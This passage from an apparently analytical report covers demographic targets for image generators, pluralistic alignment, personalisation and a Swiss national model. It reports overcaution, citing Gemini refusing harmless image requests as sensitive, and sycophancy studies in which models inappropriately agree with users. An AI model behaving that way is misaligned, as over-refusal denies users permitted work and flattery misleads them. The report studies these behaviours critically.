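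The rule would still impose a norm, because somebody has to decide which details a request must include. Requiring a doctor's sex and skin colour but not age, weight or disability would be a judgment about which differences matter. If the generator required every detail, no request would pass. Even "a 45-year-old Nigerian woman who works as a surgeon in Lagos" doesn't specify her face, her clothes or whether she uses a wheelchair.

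## People in generated images

In English, at least, a text generator can write "the doctor closed the file" without specifying the doctor's sex or skin colour, but an image generator has to draw a particular person. It could hide these traits by showing the doctor from behind, or only a pair of gloved hands, but most people who ask for a doctor want to see a face.

One picture can't show a proportion, so the norm has to set a target for what share of the doctors drawn over thousands of requests are women, Black or over sixty.

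### Four possible targets

Suppose 80% of the people in an occupation are women, and a generator shows women in 97% of its pictures of that occupation. The size of the error depends on the target. The last two rows use invented shares.

| Target | Women in the pictures should be | The generator misses by |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 47 points |
| Real-world shares | 80% | 17 points |
| Training-data shares | 90%, if that is what the training pictures show | 7 points |
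| The user's choice | 70%, if that is what the user asks for | 27 points |

All four targets require fewer women in the images here, so the developer could start correcting the generator before anyone has decided which target is right. If the generator produced 65% women, the choice of target would matter, because equal shares would require fewer women and real-world shares would require more.

In the United States, 82% of social workers are women. Gupta and Brown found that three older versions of Stable Diffusion drew women in at most 29% of pictures of social workers, below both an equal split and women's share of the workforce. The newest version drew women in about 55%, close to an equal split but 27 percentage points below their share of the workforce.

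The best argument for equal shares is that pictures influence the people who see them. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports experiments in which participants looked at six generated pictures, showing either only men or equal numbers of men and women. Those who saw the balanced set gave less biased answers afterwards than people who had seen no pictures. Telling participants that an artist had created the pictures made no significant difference. Participants answered straight after looking, so the effect may not last.

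Giving each group an equal share of the pictures misrepresents most occupations, and the result depends on who wrote the list of groups. If the list has four racial groups, each gets 25% of the pictures, however small the group is, and a group that isn't on the list may get none.

Matching real-world shares is more accurate, but someone has to choose which statistic to use. Gupta and Brown's prompt "a cleaner" could refer to American janitors, about 29% of whom are women, or to maids and housekeepers, about 89% of whom are women. For some requests, no suitable figure exists. Nizam and Davis chose not to use arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime" because those records partly reflect whom the police choose to stop. Small minorities also rarely appear when images match real-world shares. If a group makes up 1% of an occupation, there is a 90% chance that ten pictures will include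 nobody from that group.

Training-data shares have little to recommend them as a target except that nobody has to choose them. They depend on who appears in pictures online, and a generator doesn't reproduce them reliably. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) compared pictures from an early version of Stable Diffusion with 1.8 million of its training images, covering about 150 occupations. The generator exaggerated the imbalance between men and women in 56% of the occupations, matched it in 22% and reduced it in 22%. A developer would therefore have to enforce this target like any other. Training-data shares are more useful for finding out whether an imbalance comes from the data or from the model.

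When users choose the target mix of people, they can fit the picture to its purpose, such as a poster for a clinic in Lagos. But minorities then appear only when someone asks for them, and a user can choose a mix that leaves people out.

A panel could also combine targets, for example by matching the makeup of the workforce but requiring every group on a published list to appear in at least one picture in twenty. This would slightly misrepresent the makeup of some professions, but people from small groups would sometimes see themselves in the pictures.

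In the United States, a public body probably could not impose a demographic target for generated images. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out that the Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and that requiring AI companies to meet demographic quotas could amount to compelled speech. They therefore compare generators' output with census figures and leave institutions to decide what counts as fair. Companies can still adopt a target themselves, so the choice in the United States is likely to stay with developers unless they hand it to someone else.

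### What current generators draw

Mucher and colleagues tested three generators on 150 prompts, with 100 pictures for each. The prompts gave an occupation, a place or a surname, as in "a person with the last name" followed by a common American surname. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people the most and drew lighter, more uniform skin. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from the census overall, even though they had the widest range of skin tones. All three were fast, cheap versions, so their makers' best models may do better.

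Image generators' defaults for a person with no stated occupation are hard to defend under any target. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* used software to classify 3,200 pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, and about 96% of the people appeared white. The software classified nobody in the 1,600 Gemini pictures as Black or Asian. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99% of its pictures of "a human being" but in only 27.5% of its pictures of "someone".

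Age is badly skewed too, although the debate over targets mostly concerns sex and race. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared images from eight models with the world's population. In six of the models, more than 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old. Children and older people rarely appeared.

Newer models still differ widely in bias. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven models on generating emergency scenes and found that men dominated both as the person in danger and as the nearest bystander. On its overall bias score, where lower means more balanced, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image scored best at 17.55, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 24.63, and Qwen-Image-2512 scored worst at 37.12.

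Counting people also doesn't show how a generator portrays them. Alvero and colleagues used automated measures of attractiveness to score faces from 27 generators. In every generator, faces of people described as white scored higher than those of people described as Black or Nigerian. The gap between white and Black people was much smaller in photographs, so bias in the measures doesn't explain all of the gap in generated images.

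Flattering generated images may harm people who never use a generator. In a simulated hiring exercise with 570 Americans, the same researchers showed some participants applicants with very attractive generated faces. Those participants rated real-looking competitors as less trustworthy and less employable, and recommended fewer of them for interviews. Retouched photographs had no such effect. A generator could cause this harm even if it met every target for how often each group appears in its images.

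### Ways to change who appears

The simplest method is to rewrite the request before it reaches the image model. Nizam and Davis divide a batch of pictures among versions of the request, such as "a doctor with light skin" and "a doctor with dark skin", to match a target distribution. When the target was equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, this reduced the average alignment error across 30 occupations from 0.129 to 0.030.

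Rewriting can also do far worse than leaving the request alone. When Nizam and Davis tested EntiGen, an older method that adds fixed phrases to the request, its error was 0.378. In high-status occupations, 78% of the people it produced had dark skin, when the target was a third. The researchers attribute this to captions in the training data, which seldom mention light skin, so asking for it has little effect, while asking for dark skin has a strong one. A developer therefore can't assume that balanced instructions will give balanced pictures, and has to check by counting the people in the images.

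Fair Diffusion leaves the request alone and intervenes while the model is drawing. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, moving toward a picture that fits the request. Fair Diffusion adds a second push. In simplified form:

change at each step = push toward the request + s × (push toward one attribute − push toward its opposite)

Here s sets the strength of the second push, and the attributes might be "female person" and "male person". A lookup table lists the requests that need correcting. For each picture, the software picks the direction at random, with odds that match the target. Odds of 50–50 are meant to produce equal numbers of men and women, and odds of 80–20 are meant to match the workforce in the example above. Friedrich and colleagues chose equal shares for their tests, but the method works with any proportions.

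In Nizam and Davis's comparison, Fair Diffusion lowered the average error to 0.086 but raised the error for low-status occupations from 0.087 to 0.170. The model already tended to draw darker-skinned people in those jobs, and Fair Diffusion strengthened that tendency.

Random choice also works poorly for small batches. If each of four pictures has an even chance of showing a man or a woman, all four will show the same sex one time in eight. *FairGen* (2025) reduces this problem by tracking what the generator has already drawn and choosing the next attribute to bring the total closer to the target.

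Fine-tuning to a target distribution changes the model itself. During training, the developer penalises the difference between the mix of people the model draws and the target mix. The finished model needs no extra step for each request, but changing the target means training again, and outsiders can't easily find out what the target was. Rewriting the request is much easier to inspect, since the developer can show users the new wording beside the picture.

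Other tools let the user choose how varied the images are. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues, 2025) describes one built around bar charts. After generating a first batch of pictures, the user names an attribute, such as ethnicity. A language model suggests the categories, and software counts how many pictures fall into each. The user then drags the bars to the proportions they want and generates a new batch. In a test with 20 people, this was more effective than ordinary prompting or two automatic methods.

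Even user-controlled tools can change attributes the user wanted to keep. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023) describes a user who wanted pictures of children in science and chose an option for equal representation. The tool balanced age as well as sex and ethnicity, and one of the children became an older woman.

### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were soon sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that many complained the app seemed to refuse to draw white people. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google stopped the app from generating images of people about three weeks after the launch.

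The next day Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent and sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. It also wanted the feature to work for users all over the world, who may want to see people of more than one ethnicity when they ask for football players or a person walking a dog. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

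Raghavan gives two causes for the failure. Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew, but the tuning didn't account for requests where variety was plainly wrong, so Gemini varied soldiers of the Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's army, just as it varied football players. The model also became far more cautious over time than Google had intended, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan denies that Google wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. The post doesn't explain why the caution grew, or whether the tuning changed the model itself or only the requests sent to it.

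Google's aim of showing a range of people was reasonable for the cases it had in mind, but it applied that aim without checking whether the request already determined who should appear. A test on a few dozen historical subjects would probably have revealed the mistake. A generator that instead aimed to match the real make-up of the German army in 1943 would have drawn the soldiers correctly, whereas one that aims for a range of people needs an exception for every such case. Google also set the norm by itself, and the public learned about it mainly from its failures.

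Research methods can have the same fault. *FairImagen* (2025) reports that its own method and another it tested depicted more women in historically male roles than the facts supported.

### Measuring too little and too much variety

Most audits would have missed Gemini's error because they check only whether a generator draws too few kinds of people. The opposite fault, over-diversification, is adding variety where the request or the facts rule it out. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Fair Diffusion, built a test called DivBench to measure both faults (*Beyond Overcorrection*, 2025).

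DivBench has 60 prompts, and the researchers generated 100 pictures for each. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer" and "CEO", leave sex and race open. Another twenty fix the sex, either through the word itself ("actress"), through a rule (only a man can become pope) or through the historical record. The last twenty fix the race, as "samurai" does. The researchers checked these assignments against Wikipedia and Wikidata, and used a vision model to classify the people in the pictures. They calculated two scores:

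precision = correct groups shown / all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown / all groups that could correctly appear

If a generator draws only male farmers, its precision for sex is 1 because farmers can be men, but its recall is ½ because women are missing. If it draws both male and female popes, its recall is 1, but its precision is ½ because only the male popes are correct. Low recall indicates too little variety, and low precision indicates too much.

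Nearly all the generators had high precision, but their recall varied widely. Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Google's Imagen 3 and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 all drew too narrow a range of people. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but made more errors of the kind that embarrassed Google.

The researchers then tried three ways of making Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures more varied. The first steered each picture toward a random sex and race, whatever the request. This increased variety but caused errors on prompts such as "pope".

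The other two methods first used a language model, Llama 3, to judge the context. Llama 3 completed a sentence about the requested person's likely sex and descent several times, and each method used the majority answer. One used it to guide Fair Diffusion, and the other wrote it into the request. Rewriting the request did best on both precision and recall, ahead of Firefly and the unaltered model. The ranking comes from only 60 prompts, but it suggests that developers should work out what a request has already settled before they vary anything.

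DivBench's combined score gives precision and recall equal weight, so drawing only male farmers lowers a generator's score as much as drawing a female pope. This equal weighting is a value judgment on which a history teacher and an advertiser might disagree. Precision and recall measure which groups appear but not how often, so a generator that drew very few women could still score well. A developer should also measure how far each group's share of the images is from the intended share.

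Someone also has to decide which people the facts rule out of a picture. Historical facts should limit the picture only when the request is about history. DivBench treats "president of the United States" as male because every president so far has been a man. That is correct for a picture of a past president, but a girl who asks for a picture of a president may be thinking of a future one. No law bars women from the presidency, whereas church rules bar them from the papacy.

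### Pictures of several people

When someone requests a picture of "a group of nurses", the people can vary within each picture or only across many pictures. Most steering methods push everyone in a picture the same way, so they might produce one picture of four Asian nurses and another of four Black nurses. The results then look balanced only when the nurses are counted across all the pictures.

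*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) describes a method that steers the sex and race of each person in an image separately. The image model runs as usual for the first few steps. A small added model then locates each person taking shape, using the image model's internal signals about which parts of the picture belong together. The method randomly assigns each person one of eight combinations of sex and race. For the next few steps, it pushes each person's part of the picture toward the assigned combination and leaves the background alone.

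They measured variety within a picture on a scale from 0, when everyone belongs to the same group, to 1, when the people are as mixed as their number allows:

variety = −Σ p log p / log(the smaller of n and 8)

Here n is the number of people, p is the share of them in a given group, and the sum covers the groups that appear. A picture of two white men and an Asian woman scores 0.58. The table gives averages for the FLUX.1-dev model over 4,500 pictures per method, each with two to four people. The second measure runs from 0, when the races are equally common across the whole set, to 1, when everyone belongs to one race.

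| Method | Variety within a picture | Racial imbalance over all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| One push for everybody | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| A separate push for each person | 0.79 | 0.30 |

Steering everyone in a picture the same way gave the best totals but made the people in each picture more alike than they were without steering. Steering each person separately greatly increased the variety within pictures, and did so on a second model too. It also took longer, 14.6 seconds for a picture of three people compared with 7.8.

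The method ignores what the user specified, so a request for "four male doctors" would still produce women, the same kind of mistake Gemini made. The researchers suggest that software could check the request first and switch off the steering in such cases.

Images can score perfectly for variety and still be unrealistic. In an occupation that is 80% women, three people picked at random would all be women about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If every picture of three colleagues included a man, viewers would get the wrong idea of what such a workplace looks like.

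### What users want

Sixty-five people compared Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's separately steered pictures with unsteered ones. They said the steered picture had more diverse people in 88.5% of judgments, but they preferred it overall 47.4% of the time, close to an even split.

Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, found a similar division. They used a language model to rewrite requests so that the pictures would contain fewer stereotypes, which lowered an automated stereotype score by 51% to 69%. They then interviewed 17 people in the United States, who compared pictures from the original and rewritten requests. In 153 comparisons, participants chose the rewritten version 47% of the time and the original 43%, and were undecided in the rest.

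One reason is that rewriting often made pictures less specific. "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" became a request for a confident, smartly dressed person in a city. This change avoids the usual rural market scene, but it might suggest to a farmer in Bangladesh that there is something wrong with such a scene. When the researchers rewrote a request for a picture of a felon, the stereotype score fell by more than half, but the picture no longer looked much like what the user had asked for.

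The same person could also want conflicting things. One participant expected a Bangladeshi man to have dark skin and a beard, yet was disappointed to find no men among the pictures of "a beautiful person". The first set of these pictures, mostly light-skinned women with Western features, matched another participant's expectations, but they preferred a more varied set once they saw it.

People tend to react more strongly to generated images when their own group is missing or badly drawn. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) studied how people of different gender identities and nationalities reacted to Stable Diffusion's pictures. Some felt under-represented, and some were angry at how it depicted people like them. Averaging preferences across all users would hide these reactions, because most users belong to groups that the generator draws often.

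Many users want variety in things other than sex or race. When Michelessa and colleagues interviewed eight people, including several professional artists and designers, five wanted variety in style, five wanted it in colour, and one asked for a mix of ethnicities. Some wanted unequal proportions, such as mostly centred compositions with a few exceptions, so a button that balances everything would not have suited them.

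These studies are small, and none used a nationally representative sample, so developers can't learn from them which target the public would choose. A larger survey could show people sets of twenty pictures made under different targets and give half of the participants the real workforce figures. Comparing the two halves would show how many people want pictures to match the facts once they know them. Participants should see all the sets before they answer, since at least one person in Barve's study changed their mind after seeing the alternative.

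## Several answers, personal settings and national versions

Some consultations end without an agreed norm. For example, a citizens' panel on car-free streets might split into camps that reject every compromise, including any single rule on what a chatbot should recommend. The developer can then allow several outputs instead of looking for one that suits everybody.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to do this. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" In their invented figures, 50% of people want to expand them broadly, 30% with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access for cars.

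Overton pluralism means covering the whole range of reasonable views. It is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means following a perspective that someone specifies, such as one that gives priority to people with limited mobility. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population would give it.

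| Form | What one resident gets | What 1,000 residents get |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | All three positions | The same three positions each |
| Steerable | An answer that puts limited mobility first, if the resident asks for that | Different answers, depending on what each asks for |
| Distributional | One position | About 500 get broad expansion, 300 exemptions and 200 current access |

The shares determine the output only under the distributional form. If support changed to 80%, 15% and 5%, an Overton answer would still contain all three positions, as long as 5% support was enough for a position to count as reasonable.

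Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating a population, for example to test a survey before sending it to people. It also suits sets of pictures, such as images of doctors that match the real-world shares of men and women. It is a poor way to give advice, because the recommendation a resident receives would depend on chance. It also gives harmful opinions their share of the answers unless the developer excludes them first.

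### Training a model to cover more views

Someone has to decide which views an Overton answer should include. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and keeping those with enough support. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The second condition would let in popular errors such as creationism. But the definition allows further restrictions, which should include a test of evidence for factual claims.

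Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to present several views without being told to. They started from a dataset of 218,000 social situations, with views written by a language model and reviewed by people. After removing near-duplicates, they had a language model add views until each situation had at least five. They then fine-tuned their models on 16,000 examples that listed and summarised the views.

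Next came reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The model wrote a group of answers to each prompt, and software compared each answer's score with the group's average. The score had three parts:

reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + distinctness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

Coverage is the share of the reference views that the answer includes, and distinctness is the share of the answer's own views that differ from one another. Suppose the reference list for car-free streets has five views. An answer lists four views, two of which make the same point about shop takings, and matches three of the reference views. Its coverage is 3/5 and its distinctness is 3/4. The software pairs the answer's views with the reference views one to one, so a single vague sentence can't count as several.

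When Fu and colleagues removed the distinctness reward, the model's answers kept getting longer, because padding gave the model more chances to match a reference view. But too much weight on distinctness lowers coverage, since an answer with only one view is perfectly distinct. When the two rewards had equal weight, the coverage score on questions with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

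This table compares a trained 3-billion-parameter model with larger models explicitly instructed to give several views. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| Model | Fu and colleagues' own test (0–100) | Outside benchmark (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion), instructed | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion), trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion), instructed | 34.0 | 0.421 |
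| Several community models, merged | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The small model scored well above the others on the first test but below all three larger systems on the second. The first test uses the same dataset as the training, so part of the gain probably comes from learning how views are worded in that dataset. Training also helped on the outside benchmark, but much less. A trained Llama model of the same size scored higher there, at 0.424.

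The merged system is an older design. Several models, each fine-tuned on texts with a particular outlook, answer separately, and another model combines their answers. This design makes the source of each view easier to trace, but the operator has to run several models for every request.

Fu and colleagues call their reference views "human", although a language model wrote them, and they warn that the views may favour the values of majority groups. If the list of views on car-free streets omits the disabled driver's objection, the model is not rewarded for mentioning it. A developer could replace the list with statements that residents submitted to a consultation. The training method would be the same, but residents could check whether the list included their position.

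### Length, cost and false balance

Covering more views makes answers longer. If a fair account of one position takes 80 words, ten take 800, which few people would finish on a phone. More views are also harder to cover well. The trained Qwen model scored 54.6 on questions with five reference views and 42.3 on those with ten. A chatbot could instead name every main position in a sentence and expand on whichever one the user picks. An image generator has no such shortcut, because four pictures take roughly four times as much computing as one.

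A list of views can also mislead by giving a weak claim the same space as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that 2024 models struggled to do this. Support and certainty suit different questions. When a resident asks whether to expand car-free streets, the chatbot can report that half of the people surveyed favour broad expansion. When the resident asks whether earlier closures reduced shop takings, it should report what the studies found and how good they are.

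### How personal settings work

With personal settings, the software adds information about the user to the request. The user may have typed it into a settings page, or the assistant may have inferred it from earlier conversations. According to *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have memory features that extract users' traits and histories automatically. Personal settings are cheap to provide because one trained model can serve everybody. But a resident who once mentioned owning a shop may get a different answer about car-free streets without asking for one.

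A setting that users state themselves has a better claim to legitimacy than a profile inferred about them, because they have consented to it. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that users authorise from goals that somebody else defines or enforces on their behalf. Users could even authorise an assistant that challenges their opinions. An inferred profile can also be wrong about what someone thinks, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes. A wheelchair user may favour car-free streets because there are fewer cars to avoid, but a profile that records only the disability might lead the generator to argue for more parking.

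### Flattery, accuracy and reinforced opinions

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how user profiles affect flattery. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each designed to elicit agreement from a model. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the model endorsed a claim or self-assessment that called for correction or qualification. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

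A long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so the profile's length does not explain the increase. An earlier conversation with an invented user increased inappropriate agreement, even when that user was someone other than the current one. So models may become more agreeable when a conversation feels personal, in addition to using information about the user. Because the messages were designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

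*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in several models but found no increase in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it was bad at building profiles. User information also did not increase flattery in GPT 5.1.

The effect of personalisation also depends on what the user wants from the model. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of invented users with randomly chosen ages, jobs, personalities and other traits. Another model compared the answers with those given without a description. Personalised answers generally offered more emotional support. When users asked for personal advice, personalised answers also challenged the user's view of the problem more often, using the user's traits to suggest another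 explanation. When users argued about public issues such as biofuels, personalised answers were more open to the user's position.

Kelley and Riedl then had two copies of one model debate for ten rounds. The copy defending a position abandoned it significantly more often when its opponent argued from invented personal experience than when its opponent gave generic arguments. This matters for local politics, where people often argue from experience. A shopkeeper's account of a bad month is relevant evidence, but it should not change what a chatbot reports about a city's total takings.

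The studies seem to disagree about whether personalization reduces factual accuracy. Kelley and Riedl found no systematic effect on exam-style questions, while *When Personalization Misleads* reports that personal information can pull a model toward false answers that suit the user. The difference may come from the profiles. Random personality traits have little bearing on an exam question, whereas a history of complaints about cycle lanes suggests which answer about traffic would please the user. The second study also presents a remedy that restored accuracy without making the answers less personal. A model with memory may also confirm that a user told it something when its records contain no such statement, a risk that *OP-Bench* (2026) includes in its tests.

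These experiments measured models' answers but did not track whether users' opinions hardened. Kelley and Riedl cite other research in which flattering answers made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a quarrel. Something similar could happen in politics if the shopkeeper and the cyclist each spent years getting answers that left out the other's case. Wu and Bodhwani make a related distinction between personalisation and pluralism, since a system can predict each person's preferences accurately without ever showing anyone that other people disagree.

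### Limits that every user shares

Sorensen and colleagues favour letting people customise a model within fixed limits, but admit that somebody has to choose which perspectives to disallow. One reason for limits that apply to every user is that users cannot, by changing their own settings, consent on behalf of somebody else, such as the person shown in a sexual image.

The other reason is that people need shared facts to argue about a shared decision. Neighbours voting on a change to their street should get the same traffic counts, whatever their settings. A developer can enforce this by withholding the user's profile until the model has worked out the factual part of an answer, then adding it to adjust tone, level of detail and examples.

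Limits on personal settings are harder to design for political opinions. A ban on one-sided answers would stop a campaigner from getting help with a speech, which is a legitimate request. A lighter limit would let users choose one-sided answers but have the chatbot mention that other positions exist when someone asks for advice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* similarly proposes that, in political discussions, a model should recognise the user's views and introduce alternatives when appropriate.

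### Apertus, a Swiss model with its own charter

A country or community can also build a version with its own defaults. The best-documented national example is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 with its training data and code. In the talk *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, gives the political reason: "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". Schlag lists similar open projects in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union.

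The team's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes how the team chose the model's values. The team first wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, drawing on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. It then surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through an online panel and a university laboratory. Respondents read each article and answered how far chatbots should follow it, from "always" to "always not". About 88% passed an attention check.

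The report gives an average agreement of 97.3%, although the figures for the 11 articles average 96.4%. Both numbers leave out people who were neutral or unsure. With them included, about 91% of answers were favourable.

That is strong approval, but few people would oppose such a text. Its first article is that responses should be clear, accurate and useful, and its fourth is that harm should be prevented. Respondents could not propose an article or choose between rival wordings. When they ranked the articles by importance, they placed the one on collective decision-making relatively low, although it reflects the tradition of direct democracy that the team had wanted to capture. A small sample found the charter acceptable, but this does not show that the Swiss would have written it themselves.

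The model's training added another layer of interpretation. For controversial topics, the team had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rate answers from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the charter. The team told it to give only a number. Training then rewarded each answer according to how it ranked among ten others to the same question. The interpretation of Swiss neutrality in each case therefore depended on a foreign model's ratings, with no recorded reasons that a Swiss citizen could dispute.

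The report promises to open the charter to wider participation. Schlag's slides from May 2026 still describe it as "our current view", meaning the team's. Version 1.5 followed in July. Public AI, the model's international distributor, announced it in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), which describes closer adherence to the charter, now called the Apertus Charter, but no public consultation. In September the privacy company Proton added the model to its assistant, Lumo. According to Anchisi's *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (2026), this gave the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. That feedback comes from Lumo's users, who may not resemble the Swiss population.

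Switzerland has the means to do better. The AI Center at EPFL, one of the universities that developed Apertus, ran a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, with a survey beforehand and four full days of meetings. Its members wrote proposals for political authorities and the wider community. A similar assembly, with members from all the language regions, could revise the charter and review a sample of the judge model's ratings.

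*Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, SATW's interview with the ethicist Ning Wang, argues that transparency can expose political choices about data and norms but cannot settle them. Anyone can read the Apertus charter and object to it, which is more than most commercial models allow, but nobody has to act on the objection.

National origin does not guarantee accuracy or fairness either. On the team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland, the larger of the original Apertus models scored 60.2%, compared with 68.6% for a Llama model of the same size and 72.7% for a slightly larger Qwen model. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reports that Apertus reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems. A year after the launch, people had downloaded it more than four million times, but weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness, as Ibrahim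 (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

### Disagreement inside a country

The main objection to national versions is that people within a country disagree. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) reports that when ChatGPT filled in a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, seven of the 12 candidates closest to its answers came from the Green Liberals or their youth wing. A Swiss-built model that answered the same 30 questions would also be closer to some parties than others, because Swiss candidates answer them differently.

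Matching the national shares would not solve this. Wu and Bodhwani measure a model's error as half the sum of the differences between its shares and a group's, the same calculation that Anthis and colleagues used for budgets. In a country with two equally large regions, 80% of people might support car-free streets in one region and 20% in the other. A model that swapped these figures would have an error of 0.6 for each region. But an auditor who looked only at national figures would find zero error, because both the country and the model would average 50%.

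Research has paid little attention to the range of opinion within countries. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work published up to October 2026. They found ten eligible papers that tried to match a country's or region's shares and seven that steered a model toward a national perspective, but none that tested whether a model covers the range of views in a particular country.

A national version is more dangerous when a government controls it. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) argues for public AI that answers to public demands and civic principles instead of profit. That requires a public that is able to make demands. A state that punishes dissent could use the same methods to train a model that presents the official position as the national one. People there would then be the least likely to get an answer that includes the opposition's case, although they need it most. China's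 ban on generated content that incites subversion shows how law can narrow the range of answers.

To reduce this danger, a national version should cover the country's main opposing views, including those of regional and religious minorities, and residents should remain free to use other models. Publishing the model itself also helps, because critics can then test it privately and change it. A determined government could still remove all these safeguards, so an official model is riskier in a country with weak courts and no free press.

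Community versions avoid some of these problems when membership is voluntary. A religious association can offer a model trained on its own tradition, as with the Islamic training data described earlier, and members who dislike it can use another. But communities have dissenters, and use is not voluntary for a teenager whose school or parents choose the model.

### Choosing between the three methods

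| Method | Legitimacy | Pluralism | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers | Good if the people affected can add to the list of views | High for every user, within the limits of the list | Good if factual claims must pass a test of evidence |
| Personal settings | Strong for choices that affect only the user, weaker for inferred profiles | High across users, but each may see only one view | At risk when a profile suggests which answer would please |
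| National or community versions | Depends on how the public took part and whether people can leave | More variety between countries, possibly less within them | No better by default, and worse if a state suppresses facts |

Giving several answers is the safest default for contested public questions, because the developer does not have to guess what a user believes or which country's majority should prevail. Personal settings are better for tone, level of detail, picture style and similar matters, where one person's choice does not harm others. Both methods lack a list of the positions that a country's residents actually hold, and a national body is most useful for supplying one that residents can inspect and correct.

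## Checking the outputs and revising the norm

Suppose the developer has trained the chatbot to present the citizens' panel's list of positions on car-free streets fairly, and a year later the panel wants to know whether it does. The developer should check whether the chatbot follows the written rule, covers the views people hold, represents those views in proportion to how many people hold them where the norm requires it, stays accurate, and produces outputs that participants accept. The chatbot can pass some of these checks and fail others, so the developer should report each result separately.

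### Following the written rule

The developer writes requests to which the rule applies, defines a violation in advance, and counts the violations. The number of requests matters because a model that breaks the rule 1% of the time would still pass 300 in a row about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Some test requests should come in pairs that differ in one detail. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent scenarios about conflicts between different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Leaving out these pairs and refusals substantially lowered the Qwen models' measured bias. A developer therefore needs to count refusals separately from slanted analysis, which needs a different remedy.

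*Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, so a Swiss city would have to test its chatbot in each language its residents use. Checks on image generators should count unwanted variety as well as missing variety, as DivBench does.

### Covering the views people hold

A chatbot can follow the rule as written and still leave out a position that residents hold. Besides coverage, the share of people's views that an answer includes, Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity:

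validity = views that people hold and the answer includes / all views in the answer

If residents hold six views and an answer lists eight, five of which match, its coverage is 5/6 (0.83) and its validity is 5/8 (0.63). Without the validity measure, a model could raise its score by inventing views.

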